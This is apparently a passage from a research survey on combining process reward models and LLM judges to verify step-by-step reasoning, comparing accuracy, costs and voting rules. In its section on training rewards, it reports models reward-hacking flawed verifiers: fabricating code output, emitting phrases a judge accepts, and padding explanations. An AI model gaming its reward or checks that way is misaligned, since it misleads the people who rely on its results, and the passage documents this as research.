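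The models partly learned to finish their answers and format them correctly. Before training, the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 5.0 as a judge on OlympiadBench, below the 39.1 expected from random guessing, because 51% of its outputs contained no usable verdict. Some outputs looped or ran out of space, and in others the model tried to solve the problem instead of checking the solution. After training, the share of unusable outputs fell to 1.4% and the score rose to 76.3.

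Khalifa and colleagues also trained plain PRMs from the same base models on all 712,000 step labels in PRM800K. ThinkPRM beat them by up to 8 points on ProcessBench. It also did better outside mathematics, although all its training critiques were about mathematics. When the verifiers helped choose among 32 answers to each graduate-level physics question, ThinkPRM led by 8 percentage points, or about seven of the 86 questions. On 200 programming problems, it led by 4.5 points. Training on 65,000 critiques instead of 1,000 made ThinkPRM better at mathematics but somewhat worse in other subjects.

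These are all combined scores, so they don't show whether ThinkPRM misses fewer errors or raises fewer false alarms. The paper does describe a new source of false alarms, which is that ThinkPRM becomes more likely to call later steps wrong once it has called one wrong. This would not affect the first-error task, but it could matter to a user who wants every step marked. ThinkPRM's scores also tend to lie close to 0 or 1, which leaves less room to adjust its strictness with a threshold and makes them less useful in a weighted total.

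### The same labels with and without reasoning

No result so far separates the effect of written reasoning from the effect of labels. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closer in *GenPRM* because they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same data with and without written reasoning.

Their labels are based on how much each step changes the Monte Carlo success rate. A step counts as correct if the success rate after it is at least 80% of the rate before it. In the pens problem, suppose every continuation succeeds from step 2 and a quarter succeed from step 3. The ordinary hard label for step 3 is "correct", but the ratio is 0.25, so the step is labelled wrong under the new rule. GenPRM scored 75.2 on ProcessBench with this rule, 73.2 with ordinary hard labels, and 72.3 with a stricter rule under which the rate must not fall at all.

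QwQ-32B, a stronger successor to the preview model, then wrote an analysis of each step and a short program to test it. Zhao and colleagues ran the program and gave the model the result before it reached its verdict. They then compared their labels with a judge's and discarded the whole solution if the labels differed on any step. This is a consensus filter like the Qwen team's, and it removed about 51% of the candidates. The remaining 23,000 examples all came from MATH problems.

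| Verifier | Balanced F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|
| Same data, no written reasoning, 7B | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 |
| GenPRM-7B, one critique | 75.2 |
| GenPRM-7B, eight critiques | 80.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 |
| GenPRM-32B, one critique | 77.6 |
| GenPRM-32B, eight critiques | 82.6 |
| QwQ-32B, prompted as a judge | 83.7 |

Written reasoning raised the score by 15 points with a single critique. Zhao and colleagues say that GenPRM's advantage comes mainly from finding more of the faulty steps, so plain PRMs probably miss some errors because they don't write out their reasoning. The size of the effect is less certain, because the 7B model had already learned to reason at length before this training, and preventing it from writing may have handicapped it. GenPRM also learned from QwQ-32B's explanations, which contain much more information than a label. With one critique,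 it scored less than two points higher than a plain PRM of the same size that was trained on far more data.

Most of the benefit came from the written analyses. With eight critiques, the full version scored 80.5, a version trained only on the written analyses scored 78.8, and one trained only on the programs scored 69.6.

GenPRM beat plain PRMs, but no version of it beat QwQ-32B, which wrote its training examples and was the best judge available to its developers. With eight critiques, the 7B version came within about three points of QwQ-32B, so the method can make a small verifier nearly as good as a larger judge. The 32B version, which is the same size as QwQ-32B, still scored slightly lower.

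The extended version, *GenPRM* (2025), lists the extra computation as a limitation. This matters when the verifier is used to pick among candidate answers. On one set of competition problems, Zhao and colleagues found that with a small compute budget, generating more solutions and taking the most common answer worked better than using GenPRM. GenPRM did better only when the budget was large.

### Weights estimated from agreement

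A generative PRM is a single model, so it still has one set of mistakes. Weaver, the agreement-based method of Saad-Falcon and colleagues, keeps many judges and reward models separate and gives more weight to those it estimates are more reliable.

The idea is easiest to see with three verifiers. As in the last section, D is the share of flawed answers that a verifier flags minus the share of correct ones. With independent errors and half the answers flawed, the covariance for verifiers 1 and 2 is C₁₂ = D₁D₂ / 4, and likewise for the other pairs. The covariances can be measured without knowing which answers are correct. Multiplying two of them and dividing by the third leaves only one unknown:

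D₁² = 4 C₁₂ C₁₃ / C₂₃

Suppose the three covariances are 0.05, 0.0375 and 0.03. Then D₁² is 0.25 and D₁ is 0.5, which is the value for the invented judge in the last section. The same step gives 0.4 for the second verifier and 0.3 for the third. (One also has to assume that the verifiers are better than chance, because the equation fits −0.5 equally well.)

Two verifiers have only one covariance, which gives the product of their D values but not each value separately. A judge and a PRM therefore can't be weighted this way without labelled solutions or a third verifier whose errors are independent of theirs.

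Weaver also judges whole answers. It is meant to choose a good answer from many candidates, and a verifier can help with that by detecting an error without locating it. Success at this does not show that the same weights would help locate the first wrong step. For that, someone would have to estimate how often each verifier flags a step too early, flags the correct step, or passes over the error.

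### Judges that accept too much

When most of the judges are lenient, a majority vote will be lenient too. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Beyond Consensus*. Fourteen language models each wrote feedback on 366 faulty programs written by secondary-school students, and the same 14 models then judged whether each piece was valid. People labelled the feedback from six of the models, and about 7.5% of it was invalid.

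Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. They raised very few false alarms and missed most errors, which is how Sun and colleagues say PRMs behave. The strictest judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. Its d′ is 1.07, and a judge that accepts 96% and catches 25% has a d′ of 1.08, so Gemini was stricter than such a judge but no better at telling valid feedback from invalid.

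Jain and colleagues tried letting a minority overrule the rest. Under their rule, feedback counts as invalid if at least 4 of the 14 judges object. The results for single judges and for the two voting rules were:

| Rule | Valid feedback accepted (%) | Invalid feedback caught (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical single judge | over 96 | under 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 83.8 | 53.5 |
| Majority vote | not given here | 19.2 |
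| Veto by 4 of 14 | 95.5 | 30.9 |

The veto caught more invalid feedback than the majority vote but still missed over two thirds of it. Its balanced accuracy was 63.2%, lower than the 68.7% Gemini achieved alone. Its d′ was slightly higher than Gemini's, at about 1.20, so it separated good feedback from bad a little better. Requiring fewer than four objections might have turned that better separation into higher balanced accuracy, but the team chose the number of objections for a different purpose.

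That purpose was to estimate what share of a model's feedback is valid, so that developers can compare models. The veto's largest error over the six labelled models was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for the majority vote and 17.6 for the worst single judge. The team calculated the veto and majority-vote figures after repairing many verdicts that were missing or in the wrong format. Before the repairs, the majority vote was off by up to 14.8 points, while the veto was hardly affected.

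A regression did better still. Let *g* be the share of a model's feedback that is valid, *v* the share of valid feedback that a judge accepts, and *u* the share of invalid feedback that it catches. The share of all feedback that the judge accepts is then

P = *gv* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *u*)

Suppose that a judge with *v* = 0.96 and *u* = 0.25 accepts 94% of a new model's feedback. Then *g* is (0.94 − 0.75) / (0.96 − 0.75), or about 90%. This result is sensitive to the acceptance rate. If the judge had accepted 93%, the estimate would be about 86%. Jain and colleagues reduced this problem by fitting all 14 judges and all 14 models at once, using human labels for some of the models to anchor the result. With five labelled sets, the largest error fell to 1.2 points.

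The regression corrects the estimated share of feedback that is invalid, but it doesn't identify the invalid items. It could help to compare models or to estimate how many errors a judge has missed, but it can't find the first wrong step in a solution. It also assumes that each judge has the same two rates for every model's work, which may not hold for reasoning, since judges accept flawed solutions from strong models much more often than those from weak ones.

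### Graded scores from a judge

A weighted total works better with scores than with verdicts, and judges usually give a verdict or a round number. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead averages all the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each one before it writes its answer. If a judge gives a 60% probability to a rating of 15 and a 40% probability to a rating of 10, the score is 13, where an ordinary judge would answer 15.

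In the test, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged pairs of attempts at computer tasks in Terminal-Bench, one successful and one failed. It gave the successful attempt the higher score in 73.1% of pairs when using the coarsest scale and in 77.5% when using a scale with 20 levels. Averaging its scores for three separate criteria gave 78.3%, compared with 76.4% for the best single criterion.

The combination beat its best component here by about two points, but all the scores came from one judge reading whole attempts, with no PRM involved. The scoring method is the useful part for combining a judge with a PRM, because it would give both verifiers a graded score without further training.

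### Checking the faults that a judge reports

Another approach is to use the verifiers one after another. In DeepSeekMath-V2, a late-2025 system for mathematical proofs, a second model checks whether the faults that a judge reports are real. Jin and Chen's method does the same for code by running rejected programs, since a test can show whether a program is faulty.

The second check is a narrower task than judging the whole proof, because the judge's objection already identifies the supposed error and its location. However, the check can only withdraw objections, so it cannot catch errors the judge missed, and it adds a miss whenever it dismisses a correct objection.

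How well this works depends on whether the judge rejects flawed solutions for the right reason. The hypothetical judge flags 80% of flawed solutions and 30% of correct ones, which gives it a balanced accuracy of 75%. In this example, the checker confirms 90% of real faults and 30% of invented ones. If every objection to a flawed solution names a real fault, the pair flags 72% of flawed solutions and 9% of correct ones, and balanced accuracy rises to 81.5%. If a quarter of those objections name invented faults instead, the pair flags only 60% of flawed solutions and still 9% of correct ones. Balanced accuracy is then 75.5%, almost the same as the judge's alone.

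In the second case, the check still helps on the first-error task. Of the flawed solutions that remain flagged, 90% are flagged for a real fault, up from 75% before the check. A human reader would waste less time on invented faults, even though the rate of correct verdicts barely changes.

A PRM could check each objection, confirming it only if the PRM also gave the named step a low score. This would take little compute, and a lenient PRM such as Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B could remove false alarms. But that PRM also misses many errors, so it would probably dismiss many valid objections. This check might be most useful for calculations, which most of the leading judges in LSR-Ben checked poorly.

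### Calling a judge only when needed

PRMs are much cheaper to run than judges that write at length, so a user might accept the PRM's verdict when its score is clearly high or low and call a judge for the rest. The PRM and judge from the last section show what this could achieve. With each at its best threshold, the PRM's balanced accuracy is 73.9% and the judge's is 75.3%. Suppose the judge decides the 32% of solutions whose PRM scores lie closest to the threshold. The results would be:

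| Correlation between the scores | Judge decides the uncertain 32% (%) | Best weighted total of both scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.5 | 82.6 |
| 0.7 | 76.0 | 76.4 |

If the two verifiers' errors are independent, this arrangement is four points more accurate than the judge alone and uses the judge for less than a third of the solutions. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, accuracy improves little, but routing still saves calls to the judge and so may be worthwhile.

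Actual systems may do worse, because these figures depend on the PRM usually being right when its score is extreme. Jev, the scoring model that Rao and Callison-Burch studied, was sometimes wrong with high confidence, and routing would leave those errors uncorrected.

Dyve, a PRM with 14 billion parameters, decides for each step whether to answer at once or to reason first. Zhao and colleagues list its balanced F1 on ProcessBench as 55.8, well below the 73.5 they list for the plain Qwen PRM, which is half its size. The two models were trained on different data, so the comparison is weak evidence about switching itself, but it does show that spending more effort on doubtful steps does not guarantee a good verifier.

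### The test that is missing

No published study seems to have used human step labels to compare a PRM paired with a separate judge against each verifier alone. The proposal by Sun and colleagues calls for this test, which would not be hard to run.

LSR-Ben would be a good place to start, because the opposite error patterns were reported on it and it is large enough. Suppose that for 15% of flawed solutions, adding the PRM changes whether the error is located, and that the share located rises by 3 percentage points overall. Detecting this gain with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level would take about 1,300 flawed solutions, and LSR-Ben has 1,763. Hard2Verify is too small, with 200 solutions in all, but testing on ProcessBench could show whether the result also holds for mathematics, the subject most PRMs were trained on.

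Each verifier should score every step as well as give a verdict, and the judge should run with thinking mode on, as it would in practice. The researchers would set all thresholds and weights on a separate set of solutions, with more than the 40 per field that Sun and colleagues used. They could then compare at least three rules: keeping the judge's answer and using the PRM's only when the judge finds no error, adding the two scores for each step, or calling the judge only when the PRM is uncertain.

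A fourth rule would be to show the judge the step the PRM scored lowest and ask whether it is wrong. This might help the judge notice errors it would otherwise miss, but it might also lead the judge to report an error where there is none, since the question suggests that there is one. Showing the judge a randomly chosen step in some trials would separate the two effects.

A judge paired with a PRM should also be compared with the same judge called twice with different prompts, and with two judges from different companies. A second call to the same judge costs more than a PRM, but prompt ensembles have already improved proof checking without one. If either alternative helps as much as adding the PRM does, the benefit comes from having a second opinion and not from the PRM's different pattern of mistakes.

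The main result would compare the share of errors that the pair locates with the share that the better single verifier locates, when both raise the same number of false alarms on correct solutions. Publishing every verdict would also show how often a judge and a PRM miss the same error.

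## Which mistake costs more in use

The last two sections compared combinations mostly by balanced accuracy, which is the right measure when half of the solutions are flawed and a miss does as much harm as a false alarm. LSR-Ben has nearly equal numbers of flawed and correct solutions by design, but in use, flawed solutions may be much rarer, and one kind of mistake may do far more harm than the other. The share of flawed solutions and the harm from each kind of mistake both affect how strict a verifier should be, and therefore which way of combining two verifiers works best.

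### Costs and rarity

Take any piece of evidence from a verifier, such as a verdict or a score. Its likelihood ratio is the share of flawed items that produce this evidence divided by the share of correct items that do. The cheapest policy is to flag an item when

likelihood ratio > (cost of a false alarm × share correct) / (cost of a miss × share flawed)

The rule compares the expected loss from flagging an item with the expected loss from passing it. Flagging causes a loss only if the item is correct, and passing causes one only if the item is flawed.

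Suppose that 5% of steps are wrong, and a verifier catches 80% of them but also flags 10% of the correct ones. In 1,000 steps, it flags 40 of the 50 wrong steps and 95 of the 950 correct ones, so only about 30% of its flags are right. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 8. If a miss and a false alarm do equal harm, a flag needs a ratio above 19 to be worth acting on under the rule. Ignoring the verifier would then be better, because it would result in 50 mistakes instead of 105. Acting on its flags is better only if a miss does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a false alarm.

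The same rule applies to choosing between combinations of the judge and the PRM. In this example, the invented judge and PRM from earlier make independent errors and check 1,000 solutions, of which 200 are flawed. The last two columns give the weighted total of mistakes, with each false alarm counting as one.

| Reject a solution when | Misses | False alarms | Cost if both mistakes cost 1 | Cost if a miss costs 10 |
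|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either verifier flags it | 20 | 296 | 316 | 496 |
| The judge flags it | 40 | 240 | 280 | 640 |
| The PRM flags it | 100 | 80 | 180 | 1,080 |
| Both verifiers flag it | 120 | 24 | 144 | 1,224 |
| Never | 200 | 0 | 200 | 2,000 |

If false alarms and missed errors are equally bad, the best rule is to reject a solution only when both verifiers flag it, and using the judge alone is worse than using no verifier. If a missed error is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the ranking reverses, and the best rule is to reject a solution when either verifier flags it.

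A single verifier's threshold can also be set to suit the costs. In the signal detection model, its best criterion *c* is the natural logarithm of the right-hand side, divided by d′. With this threshold, the judge alone would cost 162 with equal costs and 571 when misses are expensive, so the better pair rule still has a lower cost in both columns. But if the two verifiers' scores have a correlation of 0.7, the both-flag rule costs about 170 in the first case and the either-flags rule about 612 in the second, both more than the adjusted judge alone.

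### Choosing among sampled answers

Many systems sample several answers to a question and submit one that a verifier accepts. If the verifier misses an error, the system may submit a wrong answer. A false alarm discards a right answer, which does no harm if the verifier accepts another right one. Flagging a step too early is also harmless if the rejected answer is wrong.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for this case. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt is right, and let the system submit a random answer from those the verifier accepts. Using *H* and *F* for the shares of flawed and correct work that the verifier flags, the chance that one attempt is both right and accepted is *a* = *p*(1 − *F*), and the chance that it is accepted at all is *s* = *a* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *H*). With *N* attempts, the chance of submitting a right answer is

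S = (*a* / *s*) × [1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ]

The second factor is the chance that the verifier accepts anything, and it approaches 1 as *N* grows. Success can then never exceed *a*/*s*, the share of accepted answers that are right. For the invented pair and a question that the model gets right 30% of the time, the formula gives these success rates, in per cent:

| Reject an answer when | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 4 attempts | 16 attempts |
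|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Both verifiers flag it | 29.1 | 37.5 | 40.6 | 40.9 |
| The PRM flags it | 27.0 | 37.3 | 42.6 | 43.5 |
| The judge flags it | 21.0 | 34.7 | 49.3 | 59.9 |
| Either verifier flags it | 18.9 | 32.9 | 51.0 | 72.4 |

With one or two attempts, false alarms do more harm, because the rejected answer may be the only correct one. With many attempts, missed errors do more harm, and the strictest rule works best by a wide margin. Iyengar found the same shift on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. With a single attempt, submitting only the repairs that a language model scored above 0.5 cut the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%. The best results came from using no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

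Missed errors do the most harm when several verifiers share them, because asking another verifier is then unlikely to help. Iyengar examined eight judges' verdicts, published by Saad-Falcon and colleagues. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of the eight judges, and a majority vote over nine calls to randomly chosen judges was barely better than one call. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judges shared fewer misses, and nine calls raised success by 4.8 points when there were 64 answers to choose from.

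In these calculations, a wrong answer is no worse than no answer. But *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports that when the penalty for a wrong answer is ten times the reward for a right one, the best number of attempts is zero for almost all the models, on programming problems checked by imperfect tests.

Other systems submit the answer with the highest score. They reject nothing outright, so a false alarm matters only if it pushes a right answer below a wrong one. Their accuracy depends on how often the very highest scores go to right answers, and neither the miss rate nor the false-alarm rate at a given threshold measures this.

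### Long solutions that recover from an error

If a user only wants the answer, rejecting a solution that reaches the right answer despite a wrong step is a mistake. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, measured how much this matters by training four kinds of verifier from the same base models. Two checked each step, and two assessed only whether the final answer was right. In each pair, one gave a score directly and the other wrote a critique first.

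In mathematics, the scorer that checked each step chose better answers than the scorer that judged whole solutions. The two were about equal across the 14 fields of MMLU-Pro, where the verifier that wrote critiques of whole solutions did best and the one that wrote critiques of each step did worst.

Lee and colleagues attribute the change partly to solutions that recover from an early error. In ProcessBench, 15.3% of the solutions have a wrong step but a right answer, and both step-checkers did particularly badly on these. Larger step-checkers did worse than smaller ones, perhaps because they had learned more thoroughly that one wrong step spoils everything after it. (The 15.3% also includes solutions that never corrected the error and reached the right answer anyway. A user who cares about the argument would want a verifier to reject those.)

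The paper also offers solution length as an explanation, because false alarms add up over steps. Under its assumptions, the expected squared error in the logarithm of a step-checker's score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while the bound for whole-solution verifiers does not depend on length. The experiments only partly support this. Both step-checkers were clearly worse at classifying longer solutions. But when the verifiers chose among answers, the correlation between a field's average solution length and the gain over majority vote was −0.61 for the step-checker that wrote critiques and only −0.06 for the one that did not.

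Training data may explain part of that difference. Like ThinkPRM's developers, Lee and colleagues kept a training critique only if every step matched the labels, and critiques of long solutions passed this filter less often. The step-checker that wrote critiques therefore learned from much shorter solutions than it was tested on.

When solutions are long or often correct themselves, these results favour choosing answers with a judge that assesses the whole solution. Adding a PRM under the either-flags rule could discard many solutions that corrected their own mistakes and that the judge would accept.

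### Rewards in training

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several attempts at a problem, a verifier scores them, and training makes the attempts with above-average scores more likely. If the verifier's mistakes are random, misses and false alarms should count equally. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives that the direction of learning depends only on *H* − *F*, which earlier sections call *D*. The model improves whenever *D* is above zero, and a smaller *D* mainly slows learning. For the invented pair, the either-flags rule has a *D* of 0.53, only slightly above the judge's 0.5.

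These experiments suggest that misses do slightly more harm than false alarms. *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), compares two of the runs, both with a *D* of 0.3. The trained model scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false alarms and 14.6 when most were misses, compared with 20.8 with no errors. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) also varied the two error rates separately in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, but they caution that their design cannot show which matters more.

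Real verifiers' mistakes are rarely random, and a model can learn to cause or avoid them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built such mistakes into an exact checker for arithmetic. When the checker rejected right answers in a certain format, the models learned to avoid that format and ended up about as accurate as models trained with the exact checker. When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models stopped improving too soon. When the accepted word was "python" instead, accuracy fell almost to zero, because the models learned to write code and make up its output.

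Both kinds of verifier can be exploited in this way. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of a model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted. In another run, using a PRM's scores as the reward cut a small model's accuracy on GSM8K from 71% to 31%. But in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), models trained on programming tests that let some wrong programs pass did not produce more of those programs over time. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model can find and repeat the error.

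### Training with an exact check of the reasons

Most such experiments can check only the final answer exactly. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) use a task where a program can also check the reasons. The task is to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action, by naming the decisive features of the situation. There are ten features and 124,416 possible situations, so a program can work out exactly which features were decisive.

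The team trained a model with 4 billion parameters for 150 steps against each of several faulty verifiers, while the exact one scored every attempt in the background. Before this training, the model's true score on rules it had not seen was 0.731. The main results were:

| Verifier used in training | True score at the end |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838 and 0.905 (two runs) |
| Lenient: ignores irrelevant features if the named ones suffice | 0.667 and 0.639 |
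| Lenient: rewards only completeness | 0.692 |
| Noisy, 5% of features misread | 0.821 |
| Noisy, 15% misread | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Noisy, 30% misread | 0.641 |
| Outdated: one rule missing | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | 0.865 |

The model exploited both lenient verifiers by naming too many features. In one late example, it named eight when three were decisive. In the first run with the sufficiency check, the verifier's score ended at 0.940, although the true score had fallen to 0.667.

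The noisy verifiers scored explanations too low on average, and the model learned no similar trick. Arunkumar and colleagues say these verifiers diluted the signal. But when they misread 15% or more of the features, the model did about as badly as with the lenient verifiers, so erring towards rejection is not necessarily safe. The outdated verifier also scored explanations far too low, but it usually ranked the better explanation higher and did no clear harm.

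The difference between lenient and strict verifiers appears only after allowing for how badly each one ranks explanations. Let *s* be the chance that a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, and *u* the share of training steps in which the attempts got different scores. The loss in true score was then roughly

loss ≈ 1.81 *su* for lenient verifiers, and 0.77 *su* for strict ones

With *s* = 0.2 and *u* = 0.5, the losses would be 0.18 and 0.08. The ratio of the two slopes is about 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 7.3.

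When the team repeated the experiment with different software and a second model of similar size, lenient verifiers again did more damage for the same amount of misranking. But the loss from the sufficiency check was only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 originally, and the team could not explain the difference. All the training used small models and one narrow kind of task, naming relevant features, which is quite different from writing a proof. Several verifiers, including the judge, had only one run in the original experiment. The paper also cites a contrary result on GSM8K, where random false alarms did more damage than random misses.

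Misses are also hard to notice during training. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that what a developer can observe during training is in general not enough to detect wrong answers that the verifier accepts. To find them, someone has to check a sample of accepted answers independently.

All this gives some reason to reject an attempt in training when either a judge or a PRM flags it, because a model would then have to fool both to be rewarded for a flawed attempt. The drawback is more false alarms, which do the most harm on hard problems, where only one attempt in a group may be right. If either verifier rejects that attempt, every attempt gets the same score and the model learns nothing from the problem. Gupta and Joshi report avoiding exploitation with a different arrangement, in which they consulted a PRM only when the main verifier had rejected every attempt.

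### Flags for human reviewers

For a human reviewer, a false alarm wastes the time it takes to dismiss. Suppose that checking a step takes two minutes. With the earlier verifier, which is right in 30% of its flags, a reviewer could check all 135 flagged steps in four and a half hours and find up to 40 of the 50 errors. Checking all 1,000 steps would take more than 33 hours. Flags that were too unreliable to act on automatically can therefore still save a reviewer time, so a verifier that assists people can be stricter.

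This assumes that the reviewer dismisses false alarms correctly and keeps taking flags seriously. People working with CriticGPT removed only some of its invented faults. If a reviewer grew tired of false alarms and also dismissed a quarter of the real errors flagged, the number caught would fall from 40 to 30. A reviewer who reads only the flagged steps will also not see the ten errors that the verifier missed.

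Early flags also matter more here than in the other uses, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong at the flagged step may approve the flawed solution. The risk is somewhat greater with judges if they flag too early more often than PRMs, as the leading judges did on average in LSR-Ben. A judge's written objection could help the reviewer see the mistake quickly, but it could also persuade the reviewer when it is wrong.

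A reviewer with two verifiers can start with the solutions that both flag, instead of choosing a single rule. Of the 1,000 solutions in the first table, both flag 104, and 80 of those are flawed. A reviewer who read 104 solutions at random from the judge's flags would find about 42 flawed ones, or about 58 from the PRM's flags. If the verifiers' scores had a correlation of 0.7, a reviewer who started with the shared flags would find about 62, hardly more than from the PRM's flags alone.
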